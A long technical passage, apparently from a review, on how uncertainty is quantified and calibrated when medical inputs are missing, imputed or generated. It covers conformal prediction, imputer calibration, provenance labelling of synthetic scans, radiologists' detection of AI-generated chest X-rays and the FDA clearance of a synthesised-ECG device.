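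Suppose five completed tables suggest that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10, 12, 11, 13 and 14 mmHg, and W is 4. The pooled estimate is their average, 12. The squared distances from 12 are 4, 0, 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 10, and dividing by m − 1 = 4 gives B = 2.5. Then

T = 4 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 7

The standard error is the square root of T, about 2.6. Researchers who filled the gaps only once would report a variance of 4 and a standard error of 2, and their estimate would depend on that single draw. The B/m term accounts for the error from averaging only five draws. The rule also relies on good draws, and B will usually be too small if the software keeps the regression coefficients fixed between runs.

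Rubin's rule gives the uncertainty of an estimate for a population, not of one patient's diagnosis. With four times as many patients and the same share of missing values, W, B and therefore T would all fall to about a quarter, but the uncertainty about any one patient's missing value would hardly change. In the lesion example, a large study could establish that almost exactly 30% of similar patients have a bright lesion, but each patient without a contrast scan would still have a 30% chance of having a bright lesion.

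### Why a pixel map does not show whether a lesion exists

Software often displays the uncertainty of a generated scan as a map of how much each pixel varies between draws. *Volumetric Directional Diffusion* (2026) does this for repeated outlines of a structure. If p is the share of draws that mark a given point as part of the structure, the map shows p(1 − p) at that point.

Suppose a model makes 100 draws for each of two patients. For the first patient, 30 draws show a lesion in the same place and 70 show none, so the map reads 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 there. For the second, every draw shows a lesion, but its position is split evenly between ten neighbouring places that do not overlap, so the map reads only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in each place. A doctor comparing the maps would see more uncertainty for the first patient and might overlook the second, even though all of the second patient's draws show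 a lesion. The map would also read 0.21 if 70 of the first patient's draws had shown a lesion instead of 30.

The map loses this information because it treats each pixel separately. Counting the draws that contain a lesion preserves it. The share is 30% for the first patient and 100% for the second. A radiologist or a detection program has to examine each complete draw, and any detection errors make the count less accurate. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few draws. If 6 out of 20 contain a lesion, the 95% confidence interval for the model's own probability runs from about 12% to 54%. The next section covers calibration, which is whether that probability is right for real patients.

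*Deep Bayesian Inversion* (2018) was an early example of estimating uncertainty about a structure in an image rather than about single pixels. It sampled possible CT images from data at 2% of the normal radiation dose, then used the samples to test whether a suspected dark spot in the liver was real.

More recent work also looks beyond single pixels, although much of it measures regions or organs rather than counting lesions. *Deep Image Prototype Learning with Geometric Heat-Kernel Priors* (2026) compares each draw with the average image using structural similarity, which can detect coherent changes that a pixel map misses. *Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Computed Tomography* (Teneggi, Stayman and Sulam, 2025) uses a segmentation program to find nine structures in CT scans and gives each its own margin of uncertainty.

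Teneggi and colleagues allowed 10% of the points in a scan to fall outside their intervals. Methods that applied this limit to the whole scan met it partly by making the background's intervals wider than necessary, while more than 10% of points in the organs fell outside theirs. When Teneggi and colleagues applied the limit to each organ separately, the average interval in one reconstruction test widened from 9.0% to 12.4% of the brightness range. These intervals are for brightness, so they do not give the probability that an organ contains a lesion.

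Better estimates of pixel variance may not help either. In *Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?*, Ribas and Oliveras Tous (2026) calculated the exact value of one widely used measure of variance for six diffusion models under 14 conditions. In four conditions, pixels with higher variance tended to have slightly smaller errors, with correlations as low as −0.13. All four involved models of small photographs tested on real pictures. The reversal did not appear when the researchers tested the models on images the models had generated, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed it.

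Ribas and Oliveras Tous also tested other uncertainty maps on models that predict a patient's follow-up brain MRI or lung CT scan from an earlier one. Those maps tended to show higher uncertainty where the errors were larger. But this link mostly disappeared in the regions that had changed between the two scans, which are often the regions a doctor most needs to assess. This happened both with repeated draws and with the researchers' own method, which needs less computation.

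### Gating unreliable features

Some multimodal systems use uncertainty internally to limit the influence of a doubtful input. *Probabilistic Feature Imputation and Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Federated Aggregation* (Shahid, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed for hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging patient records. All of the hospitals have chest X-rays, but only some also have written reports.

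Their network, P-FIN, does not write the missing report. It predicts the 256 numbers, or features, that a language model would have used to summarise it, with a mean and a variance for each. The system then multiplies each mean by a gate:

g = sigmoid(−log σ²) = 1 / (1 + σ²)

A variance of 0.1 leaves 91% of the feature, and a variance of 9 leaves 10%. The diagnostic model combines the gated features with those from the X-ray. When the hospitals pool their models, hospitals with lower average uncertainty also get more weight.

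Shahid and colleagues simulated ten hospitals with two public datasets and tested the detection of 14 findings. The table gives the average AUC, multiplied by 100.

| Treatment of missing reports | 8 of 10 hospitals lack reports | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 72.6 | 75.6 | 77.9 |
| One predicted value per feature | 77.4 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| P-FIN | 79.9 | 81.7 | 83.1 |
| P-FIN with weighting of hospitals | 82.8 | 84.1 | 85.9 |

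Average imputation error rose steadily across ten groups of cases sorted by predicted variance, so the predicted uncertainty was informative. However, the study did not test P-FIN without the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

The gate may also have little effect. The system scales each report's features so that their squares add up to 1, which makes the average square 1/256. Even a network that always predicted zero would therefore have an average squared error of only about 0.004. If the predicted variances match errors of that size, a typical gate stays above 0.99 and suppresses almost nothing. The weights based on uncertainty would also be nearly equal across hospitals, so part of the gain from weighting might come from giving small hospitals more influence. Tests with the gate fixed at 1 and with equal weights would settle both points.

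The simulation also drew its X-ray-only hospitals from one dataset and its hospitals with reports from another. P-FIN's variance covers only aleatoric uncertainty, so it may not reflect the difference between the two groups of patients. Shahid and colleagues leave epistemic uncertainty to future work.

### Weighting the available inputs without reconstruction

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities*, avoid recovering the missing modality at all. Their method, AUM, represents each available modality by a mean and a spread σ, then combines the modalities with weights that favour a small spread:

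weight of modality j = exp(ϑ/σⱼ) / sum over all modalities k of exp(ϑ/σₖ)

The constant ϑ controls how strongly the weights respond to differences in spread. If ϑ is 1, a modality with a spread of 0.5 gets a weight of 73% and one with a spread of 1 gets 27%. A missing modality starts with high uncertainty, so the system doesn't need to generate a replacement for it.

Gong and colleagues added AUM to an existing system called MUSE and tested it on two American intensive-care databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU. They also tested a version without the separate uncertainty for each modality. The figures are AUCs.

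| Prediction | MUSE | MUSE with AUM | AUM without uncertainty for each modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 0.900 | 0.923 | 0.919 |
| Readmission, MIMIC-IV | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.725 |
| Death, eICU | 0.902 | 0.923 | 0.910 |
| Readmission, eICU | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.786 |

AUM improved all four predictions, but in three of them it kept more than 70% of the gain without the uncertainty for each modality, so other parts of the design must account for much of the improvement. One candidate is the formula that combines the variances, because replacing it with a learned one removed most of the gain on MIMIC-IV.

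The researchers also tested AUM by removing modalities. It kept an AUC of about 0.85 with half of the modalities missing completely at random, but with only up to 30% missing when they were missing not at random. The researchers did not report whether the predicted spreads matched actual errors, so the spreads are better understood as weights inside the model than as uncertainty to show a doctor. The formula for a patient's variance supports this reading because it adds a positive amount at every step of the calculation, so the variance can never fall as evidence comes in.

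### Tracing uncertainty to a missing modality

A doctor who sees an uncertain result may want to know which missing test is responsible. Moayedikia's system, MCCF, is designed to help with this. It has a separate output for each modality, which gives an amount of evidence for each possible answer. With K possible answers and total evidence E, the *vacuity*, or lack of evidence, is

u = K / (K + E)

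With ten possible answers, evidence of 40 gives a vacuity of 0.2. A missing modality supplies no evidence, so its vacuity is 1 and it does not affect the combined result. The system then returns a set of possible answers, using a separate conformal threshold for each missingness pattern. The next section discusses the coverage this guarantees.

Moayedikia tested MCCF on artificial data, spoken and written digits, sentiment in videos and humour in recorded talks, but not on medical data. In the digit test, average vacuity was 0.19 with both modalities, 0.24 with only the image and 0.37 with only the sound. In the humour test, it was 0.07 to 0.09 when the words were available and 0.19 to 0.20 when they were missing, which fits the idea that most of the humour is in the words.

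This pattern arises partly because the rule that combines modalities adds their evidence together even when they support different answers. Adding a modality therefore tends to lower the vacuity whether or not it improves accuracy. In the sentiment test, adding sound and video to the words reduced vacuity from 0.24 to 0.17, but accuracy stayed at 45.3%. Video alone was more accurate than sound alone but had higher vacuity.

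The comparisons are averages over many cases, and Moayedikia cautions that they do not show that obtaining the missing modality would reduce the uncertainty in a particular case. The vacuity of a missing modality cannot show this either, because it is always 1, however informative the missing test would have been.

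## Whether stated uncertainty is right when inputs are missing

Developers can check stated uncertainty by comparing it with what turns out to be true. Suppose a generator's draws show a lesion about 30% of the time for each of 200 patients. If the stated uncertainty is right, about 60 of them have a lesion. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is *calibration*. For a number, such as a missing laboratory result, the usual check is *coverage*, the share of cases in which a stated interval contains the true value. An imputer's 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the missing values.

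An estimate can be well calibrated without being useful. If 30% of a population has a lesion, a generator that ignored each patient's scans and drew a lesion 30% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its output would not help identify which patients have one.

### Accurate imputers with poor calibration

Hossain and Milani compared the calibration of six imputers. They deleted entries from five complete numeric tables of 178 to 20,640 rows, so they knew the true value of every missing entry. They simulated all three missingness mechanisms. To simulate data missing at random, for example, they deleted more entries in rows where another variable was above its average.

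They obtained uncertainty by running the whole imputer five times, by drawing 20 or 50 values from one trained model, or by having the model predict a variance. Few of the imputers allow all three, so they tested 11 versions in total. For each confidence level q from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points, they calculated the share of true values inside the imputer's intervals. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap:

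ECE = average over q of |coverage at level q − q|

If an imputer's 50% intervals contain 30% of the true values and its 90% intervals contain 60%, the imputer is overconfident, because its coverage falls short by 20 and 30 percentage points.

The table shows the average error on a set of wine measurements with 30% of entries missing completely at random. Errors are measured in standard deviations of each variable, so filling every gap in a bell-shaped variable with its average would give an error of about 0.80.

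| Imputer | How it fills a gap | Average error, wine data | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | Chained regressions with random error added | 0.78 | Most reliable overall |
| SoftImpute | Assumes that a few hidden factors explain the whole table | 0.60 | Worst overall, with intervals far too narrow |
| OT-Impute | Adjusts values until random subsets of rows have similar distributions | 0.57 | Poor, too narrow in some cases and too wide in others |
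| GAIN | Trains one network to fool another that looks for filled-in entries | 0.79 | Poor, with intervals too wide |
| MIWAE | Variational autoencoder | 0.57 | Good |
| TabCSDI | Diffusion model | 1.05 | Good on the wine data, mixed on the energy data |

TabCSDI was the least accurate imputer on the wine data but had a low calibration error. SoftImpute was much more accurate but badly calibrated, because it returns a single answer. Its runs differ only by numerical noise, which is almost useless for estimating how wrong the answer might be.

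Some of this conflict may come from the scoring. A random draw is typically about 1.4 times as far from the truth as the mean of the same distribution, so an imputer that adds random error, as MICE does, looks less accurate if each run is scored separately. Hossain and Milani present the calibration errors in graphs, which are better for ranking the methods than for comparing them precisely. More runs lowered the error, but the improvement levelled off at about five runs.

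Accuracy and calibration both tended to get worse as the gaps depended more on the data. On a table of chemical properties, the average error of MICE was 0.33 with values missing completely at random, 0.34 with values missing at random and 0.52 with values missing not at random. The housing data were an exception, perhaps because their variables are so closely related.

Averaging the calibration error over all variables can also hide opposite mistakes, because they can partly cancel out. On the energy data, for example, TabCSDI was overconfident about variables that were easy to predict and underconfident about difficult ones.

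### Conformal prediction on filled-in data

*Conformal prediction* uses held-out cases to correct a model's intervals, so it doesn't depend on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, studied how it behaves when a predictive model's inputs have gaps. One of their applications was predicting the platelet count of severely injured patients on arrival at hospital, which helps doctors anticipate the need for a transfusion. The common version, *split* conformal prediction, could work like this:

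1. Divide earlier patients with a measured platelet count into a training set and a calibration set of 99 patients.
2. Fit the imputer and the predictive model on the training set.
3. Fill the gaps in the calibration set with that imputer, predict each patient's platelet count, and record how far the prediction is from the measured count.
4. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90.
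5. For a new patient, fill the gaps in the same way, make a prediction, and report it plus or minus that error.

If the 90th smallest error is 60 and the prediction is 210, the interval runs from 150 to 270.

The method works because the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This requires the calibration patients and the new patient to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same population. If no two errors are equal and the calibration set has n patients, coverage lies between the target and the target plus 1/(n + 1).

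Zaffran and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds after imputation if the imputer treats calibration patients and new patients alike. It holds regardless of why values are missing or how crude the imputation is. A bad imputer produces larger errors in step 3, which widen the intervals.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. With 99 calibration patients, a particular hospital's coverage will usually be between about 84% and 95%. The interval is for the platelet count, not the missing inputs. Step 3 needs the true value of whatever the interval describes, and an input that nobody measured has no true value on file.

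### When the average hides a failing group

Suppose 90% of patients have complete data and 94% coverage, while the other 10% lack an important input and have only 54% coverage. The average is

0.90 × 94% + 0.10 × 54% = 84.6% + 5.4% = 90%

The intervals meet the guarantee of 90% coverage across all 1,000 patients, but they miss the true value for 46 of the 100 patients with incomplete data, compared with 54 of the 900 with complete data. If the errors in each group follow a bell curve, they must be about 2.5 times as large in the incomplete group. For 90% coverage in both groups, the intervals would have to be 2.2 times as wide for patients with incomplete data and about 13% narrower for the rest.

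Missing inputs cause this problem even if the outcome is equally noisy for everyone. Zaffran and colleagues derive the shortest possible interval for a model in which the outcome is a weighted sum of bell-shaped inputs plus noise. If one input with weight β is missing, the width of a 90% interval is

width = 2 × 1.645 × √(β² × variance of the missing input given the others + variance of the noise)

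The interval needs to be widest when the missing input has a large weight and the other inputs predict it poorly. In one of the simulations, three closely related inputs have weights of 1, 2 and −1. The formula gives a width of 3.3 when all three are measured and 4.8 when the second is missing. The general version gives 6.1 when the first and second are both missing.

Zaffran and colleagues used a more flexible form of conformal prediction, *conformalized quantile regression*, in which the model predicts a lower and an upper limit for each patient. The error in step 3 is then how far the true value lies outside those limits, or a negative number if it lies inside. They also gave the model the mask, so the intervals could in principle widen for patients with missing values, but with limited training data the intervals did not widen enough.

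Coverage can be much lower for some combinations of missing inputs than it is overall. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated ten inputs, which can be missing in 1,024 combinations. Standard conformal prediction on imputed data had 90.6% coverage overall, but coverage was below 90% for over 100 combinations and only 61.8% for the worst.

Prediction intervals can also be too narrow for incomplete records when the values were missing from the original data, not removed by researchers. Kong, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data*, predicted foreign investment in Chinese provinces from three economic indicators. Conformalized quantile regression had 90.0% coverage overall, but only 76.6% for records that lacked the amount of foreign capital used. With a method that corrects for which values are missing,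 coverage for those records was 89.9%, and their intervals were about 80% wider than those for complete records.

### Matching the calibration cases to the new case

One remedy is to calibrate each missingness pattern separately, as Moayedikia's system does. Each pattern then gets its own guarantee, whatever the reason for the gaps, as long as new patients with that pattern resemble earlier ones. But a finite 90% interval needs at least nine calibration patients with the same pattern. With eight, the width would depend on the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval is infinitely wide. With dozens of laboratory tests, most patterns have no calibration patients.

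Zaffran and colleagues instead give other patients' records the same gaps as the new patient's. Suppose the new patient lacks creatinine and potassium results. Their *exact* version selects calibration patients who lack no other results, hides any creatinine and potassium results they have, fills the gaps and calculates the prediction errors. Those errors then come from predictions made with the same results missing as for the new patient.

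This version discards a calibration patient who lacks, say, a liver test, which can leave too few calibration patients. The *nested* version keeps that patient, hides their creatinine and potassium, and temporarily hides the new patient's liver test. It repeats this for every calibration patient and combines the resulting intervals. The combined interval is usually too wide, because many of the comparisons hide values that the new patient has.

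Kong and colleagues tested both versions on the three-input simulation, with 250 calibration cases and inputs missing completely at random. Each cell gives coverage, then interval width.

| Missing inputs | Standard method | Exact masking | Nested masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0%, 4.3 | 89.4%, 3.8 | 98.4%, 6.0 |
| The most important | 78.9%, 4.3 | 89.0%, 5.7 | 98.9%, 8.5 |
| The most important and one other | 65.9%, 4.3 | 90.0%, 7.4 | 99.6%, 11.3 |
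| All patterns together | 89.8%, 4.3 | 90.0%, 4.4 | 98.7%, 6.9 |

Exact masking hardly changed the average width. It mainly moved width from complete cases to incomplete ones.

The platelet study had 28,855 patients and seven inputs, each missing in up to 24% of cases. For every pattern of missing inputs that Zaffran and colleagues examined, masking brought coverage closer to 90% and shortened the average interval. But they left out seven patterns that had too few patients for a fair comparison, and calibration is hardest for rare patterns.

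The proof for both versions assumes that values are missing completely at random. The nested version also requires that losing more inputs never makes the outcome easier to predict. The randomness assumption matters because hiding a creatinine result imitates a patient whose blood sample was lost, but not one whose doctor saw no reason to order the test and who may differ in ways the record does not show.

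### Newer methods and what they assume

The reweighting method of Fan, Park and colleagues is meant to correct for such differences. It first fills the gaps in the calibration set with random draws, then hides the values that the new patient is missing. A classifier learns to distinguish these altered records from those of real patients with the same pattern of missing values. If it gives a record a probability p of being real, the record's weight is p/(1 − p), so probabilities of 75% and 25% give weights of 3 and 1/3. In a variant called ARC, the weights are instead used to choose which calibration records to keep.

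The classifier uses only observed inputs and known outcomes, so this approach can work even when the chance that an input is missing depends on the missing values themselves. If the weights are right, the coverage guarantee holds no matter why inputs are missing. But developers have to estimate the weights, and coverage can fall by up to the difference between the estimated and true distributions. In a simulation with 100 inputs, the weighted version covered about 88% of cases instead of the intended 90%, while ARC covered 91%.

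With ten inputs, half of the entries missing and 100 calibration cases, the intervals were about 30% narrower on average than with nested masking. On real measurements of concrete strength with artificial gaps, they were 10% to 12% narrower. The weights may have contributed little in the simulation, since coverage for the worst pattern was still about 89% when Fan, Park and colleagues left them out. However, the gaps were completely at random, which is easier to handle than the cases the method was designed for.

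Kong and colleagues treat this as a fairness problem, since a patient should not get a less reliable interval because a result is missing. They select and mask calibration cases much as exact masking does, then give more weight to those most similar to the new case. A second, *localised* version also adjusts the interval to the typical error among similar cases. They describe their assumption about missingness as milder than Zaffran and colleagues', but their theorems on coverage for each missingness pattern still require data to be missing completely at random.

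In a simulation with five inputs, the average width was 5.2 for the localised version and 5.5 for exact masking. These widths are not fully comparable, because the two methods used networks with different training objectives. Both methods still had coverage close to 90% when which inputs were missing depended on the missing values themselves. This is encouraging, but the proof does not cover this case.

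Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imputation*, train decision trees that accept incomplete records, so missing values don't have to be imputed. They then use the trees' outputs and the mask, which marks the missing inputs, to learn how wide each interval should be. One version guarantees the target coverage, under any missingness mechanism, among all patients who lack a given input, such as a creatinine result. Another guarantees it for each full pattern of missing inputs that occurs in the calibration set. For patterns that don't occur there, the guarantee is only approximate and depends on how well the trees represent the pattern.

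In a test predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care, with 300 inputs and 1,000 calibration cases, the tree method produced the narrowest intervals of the methods that finished. Across 50 patterns of missing inputs, its average shortfall below 90% coverage was under half a percentage point, slightly more than for the two reweighting methods. The patterns with less than 85% coverage were very rare in the calibration set. Replacing the tree outputs with values imputed by MICE raised the average shortfall to 4.9 points and barely changed the interval width. On the concrete data, the tree method had the smallest shortfall but wider intervals than its competitors.

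| Method | Main assumption | Coverage guaranteed for | Interval width in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | Exchangeable cases | The average over all patterns | Too narrow for some patterns, too wide for others |
| Exact masking | Gaps completely at random | Every pattern | Close to the target, but unusable with too few matching cases |
| Nested masking | The same, and losing inputs never reduces uncertainty | Every pattern | Usually widest |
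| Reweighting | Correct weights | Every pattern | About 10% to 30% narrower than nested masking |
| Localised | Gaps completely at random | Every pattern | Slightly narrower than exact masking |
| Tree outputs | Independent cases from one population | Each missing input, or each pattern seen in calibration | Narrowest on hospital data, wider on concrete data |

### Conformal intervals for generated images

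Developers can calibrate a generated image in a similar way if they have real scans from earlier patients. They use repeated draws to set a lower and an upper limit for the brightness of each pixel. They then widen all the intervals by the same factor until, on average, no more than 10% of pixels in the calibration scans fall outside their intervals. To account for the limited number of scans, they include in the average one hypothetical scan with every pixel outside its interval. With 99 real scans, the average across those scans has to be at most 9.1%, because (99 × 9.1% + 100%)/100 is about 10%.

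The 10% limit applies to the share of all pixels that lie outside their intervals, so it does not guarantee that the intervals cover lesions. Small lesions take up so little of a slice that a generator could replace every one with normal tissue, and every lesion pixel could lie outside its interval, without noticeably changing that share. Teneggi and colleagues, whose CT intervals the previous section describes, apply the limit to each organ separately. This is stricter, but a lesion 10 mm across would still make up only about 0.5% of a liver that fills 150 square centimetres of a slice.

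Intervals that are right for every pixel may also fail to answer the doctor's question. In the earlier lesion example, brightness is 100 for 30% of patients and 0 for the rest, so a 90% interval has to run from 0 to 100. This interval includes the right value for every patient, but it also includes values that no patient has, such as 50, and it does not give the chance of a lesion.

A more useful approach is to make the presence of a lesion the target. For each new patient, the system would return "lesion", "no lesion" or both. But if only 5% of patients have a lesion, a system that always returned "no lesion" would have 95% coverage and miss every lesion. Developers can avoid this by calibrating separately on patients who have a lesion, so that the system's answer includes "lesion" for at least 90% of them. This requires enough real scans with lesions.

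### Errors that the spread of draws cannot reveal

An imputer's draws can agree with one another because they all contain the same error. Suppose an imputer was trained on haemoglobin values from a laboratory whose analyser read 2 g/dL too low. For a group of similar patients, its draws centre on 12 g/dL with a standard deviation of 1, while the true values centre on 14 with the same spread. Its 95% intervals run from about 10 to 14 and contain only about 48% of the true values. More draws would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

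Conformal calibration against correct measurements would reveal this error. The 90th percentile of the distance from 12 is about 3.3, so the interval would widen to 8.7–15.3. Its coverage would be right, but it would be wider than necessary because the method compensates for the bias without removing it. If the calibration results came from the same faulty analyser, calibration would not reveal the error.

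The patients may also differ from those in the training and calibration data. If a new hospital treats sicker patients or uses another scanner, for example, exchangeability can fail. It can also fail when an input is missing more or less often than before. In the example with 94% and 54% coverage, if a shortage of test kits raises the share of incomplete records from 10% to 50%, average coverage falls to 74%, even if nothing changes within either group. A method with 90% coverage for each pattern of missing inputs would keep its average coverage in this case, but could lose it if different kinds of patients began to lack the test.

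When the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, the imputer is trained on patients who differ from those whose values it must fill in. Suppose that, among patients with otherwise identical records, a blood marker averages 4 in those whose doctors ordered the test and 2.5 in those whose doctors did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A well-calibrated imputer trained on the tested patients gives a 90% interval of about 2.4 to 5.6. That interval contains the true value for only about 56% of the untested patients, the only ones who need imputed values.

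This is consistent with the result that conformal prediction works for any missingness mechanism, because that result concerns an outcome such as the platelet count, which the hospital measured in calibration patients with and without missing inputs. The missing marker itself is known only for patients whose doctor ordered the test, so untested patients cannot be used to calibrate predictions of it.

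### Hiding known values and collecting new ones

A hospital can test an imputer by hiding values it already has and comparing the imputed values with them. This can reveal programming errors, intervals that are too narrow, and patterns of missing data for which coverage is poor. The test should imitate the gaps that occur in practice. Laboratories often measure creatinine and urea from the same sample, so patients missing one tend to be missing the other. If the test hides only creatinine, the imputer can use the urea result, which it could not do for a patient missing both.

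Researchers can also hide values according to a rule that depends on those values, as Hossain and Milani did. This tests how a method performs under one form of missingness. It cannot show whether the hospital's missing values have that form, because every hidden value is one that a doctor chose to measure.

Checking the imputer's intervals for untested patients requires testing some of them. The hospital could randomly select patients whose doctors did not order the test, run it, and count how often the intervals contain the result. With 200 patients and true coverage of 90%, the estimate would usually be within about 4 percentage points of the true coverage. Even 50 patients would be enough to detect coverage of 56%. The selection has to be random because doctors asked to choose would probably pick the patients they were most worried about. The hospital also has to run the test before the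 true value changes.

Some gaps can't be checked this way. A hospital cannot inject contrast into patients with a severe allergy to it, or scan patients who are too ill to lie still. For a missing number, analysts can instead test how much the conclusion depends on the assumption about missingness. In the marker example, they could lower the imputed values by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and see whether the predicted risk crosses the treatment threshold. If it does not, the unknown difference between tested and untested patients matters less for that decision. If a small shift makes the risk cross the threshold, the imputer's stated uncertainty is too weak a basis for choosing a treatment, however well the imputer performed on hidden values.

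## Labels, permitted uses and rules of evidence

A doctor can use the results of calibration tests only if the doctor knows that an input was generated, which model produced it and which patients the hospital tested that model on. Someone has to record these facts when the software produces the input, and every system that later handles the input has to keep them.

### What the record should contain

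*Provenance* is the record of where an input came from and what was done to it. For a generated contrast scan, it could look like this:

| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Generated; no contrast scan took place | A surgeon assumes that the patient had a real contrast scan |
| Source inputs | T1, T2 and FLAIR scans of 3 March | A doctor counts the same evidence twice |
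| Model and version | Generator 2.1, trained on adults with glioma | Nobody notices that an update has changed the images |
| Missingness pattern | Contrast scan missing because of an allergy; other sequences measured | The hospital applies error rates from patients with different gaps |
| Uncertainty | Bright lesion in 30 of 100 draws, with calibration results for similar patients | One sharp image looks certain |
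| Permitted uses | Locating a known tumour, but not grading it or ruling out enhancement | A reader uses the scan for a task that nobody tested |

Software needs the missingness pattern too. *Lluna* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of separately trained models that each handle one kind of input. As inputs went missing, the combination lost its advantage over a single model and sometimes did worse, even though the single model's input had not changed. The paper's system therefore receives a yes-or-no indicator of whether each input is present. Tests that removed an input also removed every feature computed from it. A hospital needs the list of source inputs for a similar reason. If a T1 scan turns out to belong to another patient, staff have to withdraw everything generated from it.

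### What existing formats can mark

Hospitals store most medical images in the DICOM format, which combines the pixels with a header of labelled fields. One field shows whether the pixels are original or derived from other images. Others can list the source images, describe the processing and name the software version. DICOM also has a "Synthetic Data" field for artificially made content, but it is optional. The "derived" label is too broad to replace it, because it also applies to an ADC map that a scanner calculates from real diffusion images.

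The usual image header has no dedicated field for permitted uses or for the chance that a lesion is real. A developer can put this information in free text, a private field or a separate report, but another hospital's software may ignore it.

Many systems exchange laboratory results in a format called HL7 FHIR. An entry can show how a result was obtained and which other results it came from, and a linked provenance entry can identify the software that produced it. If a result is missing, a coded field can give the reason. But FHIR does not allow an entry to contain both a value and a reason for its absence, so software that fills in an estimated creatinine value has to delete the reason. To keep both, it should leave the original entry without a value and put the estimate in a second one.

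### How labels get lost

A screenshot of a scan copies the pixels but not the header. Exporting the scan as a JPG usually loses the header too, and anonymisation software may delete header fields that could identify a patient or hospital. A visible label in the image survives a screenshot unless someone crops it out. In a table, the label is often in a separate column, which an analyst can easily omit when copying the values.

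Retraining can then spread the error to new patients. Suppose a hospital has real contrast scans from 1,000 patients whose other scans look alike. Of the 300 with a bright lesion, 90% have a high-grade tumour, compared with 10% of the other 700. The hospital also has generated contrast scans for another 1,000 such patients. The generator drew a bright lesion at random in 30% of these scans, so 34% of the patients have a high-grade tumour whether or not their generated scan shows a lesion.

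If the labels are lost, a new model learns from all 2,000 scans together. It estimates a 62% chance of a high-grade tumour with a bright lesion and 22% without one. For a patient with a real contrast scan, the correct figures are 90% and 10%. With the labels, the model could have learned to treat the two kinds of scan differently.

### Radiologists often miss generated X-rays

Labels would matter less if doctors could recognise generated images by eye. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 real chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or pneumonia. For each X-ray, two general-purpose image generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, produced images of the same condition, either from a text description alone or from the text and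 a normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age.

Four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience judged the 320 real and 1,280 generated images one at a time. They knew which finding each image was supposed to show but not how many of the images were generated.

| Images | Share judged to be AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Gemini, text only | 63.5% |
| GPT, text only | 48.7% |
| Gemini, text and a normal X-ray | 37.8% |
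| GPT, text and a normal X-ray | 30.2% |
| Real X-rays | 7.6% |

Overall, the radiologists identified 45.0% of the generated images. When the generator had started from a normal X-ray, they identified only 34.0% and showed little agreement on which images were generated (kappa 0.13).

Each radiologist then saw the images of this second kind that they had missed, paired with real X-rays of the same condition, and had to pick the generated image in each pair. They were right 79.1% of the time for GPT images and 84.4% for Gemini images, where guessing would give 50%. Individual accuracy ranged from 61.3% to 98.4%. A doctor using a recovered input usually can't make this comparison, because the real image is missing.

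Visual checks would work even less well if generated images were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 X-rays are generated from normal ones, and the radiologists' error rates stay the same. They would flag about 34 of the generated images and about 750 of the real ones, so fewer than 5% of their warnings would be correct. The error rates would probably change in practice, because 80% of the images in the study were generated, which may have affected the radiologists' vigilance.

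The study came from one hospital, and the radiologists viewed standardised copies instead of the original files. It tested whether they could recognise generated images but did not test whether they could diagnose correctly from them. The generators never received the real X-ray they were imitating, so the study does not show how accurate a recovered input would be. Images from other generators may be easier to spot, as they were in the breast MRI study by Liebert and colleagues.

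Wang and colleagues conclude that hospitals need verifiable records as well as careful readers. They recommend measures such as invisible watermarks, digital signatures and *hashes*, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. A signature can show which system issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that a lesion in the image is real. Converting a scan to JPG changes its hash, so a check against the original hash would fail even if the picture looked the same.

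### The HeartBeam clearance

Even a well-labelled input needs limits on its use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the uses that manufacturers propose for medical devices. In December 2025, it cleared software from the company HeartBeam that synthesises a 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG) from three measured leads.

A standard ECG shows the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles, called leads. HeartBeam's device is the size of a credit card and records three leads for 30 seconds through electrodes that touch the chest and fingers. The software converts them into 12 leads with a *transformation matrix*, a table of weights. In its simplest form,

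v = Ms

Here s contains the three measured signals at one moment, v contains the 12 synthesised leads, and M contains 12 × 3 = 36 weights. The software sets the weights for each patient using a real 12-lead ECG from that patient. The result is partly observed and partly inferred.

HeartBeam applied for 510(k) clearance, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. It compared its software with HomeTrak Plus, a heart monitor that also derives 12 leads from three. In November 2025, FDA refused the application because it did not find the software substantially equivalent.

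On 26 November, HeartBeam said that its clinical study had met its goals and that changes to the proposed labelling could resolve FDA's remaining concerns. It expected an appeal to take about 60 days. FDA reversed its decision and cleared the software on 8 December. HeartBeam did not describe FDA's concerns in detail in its statements, so it is unclear how much the permitted uses changed during the appeal.

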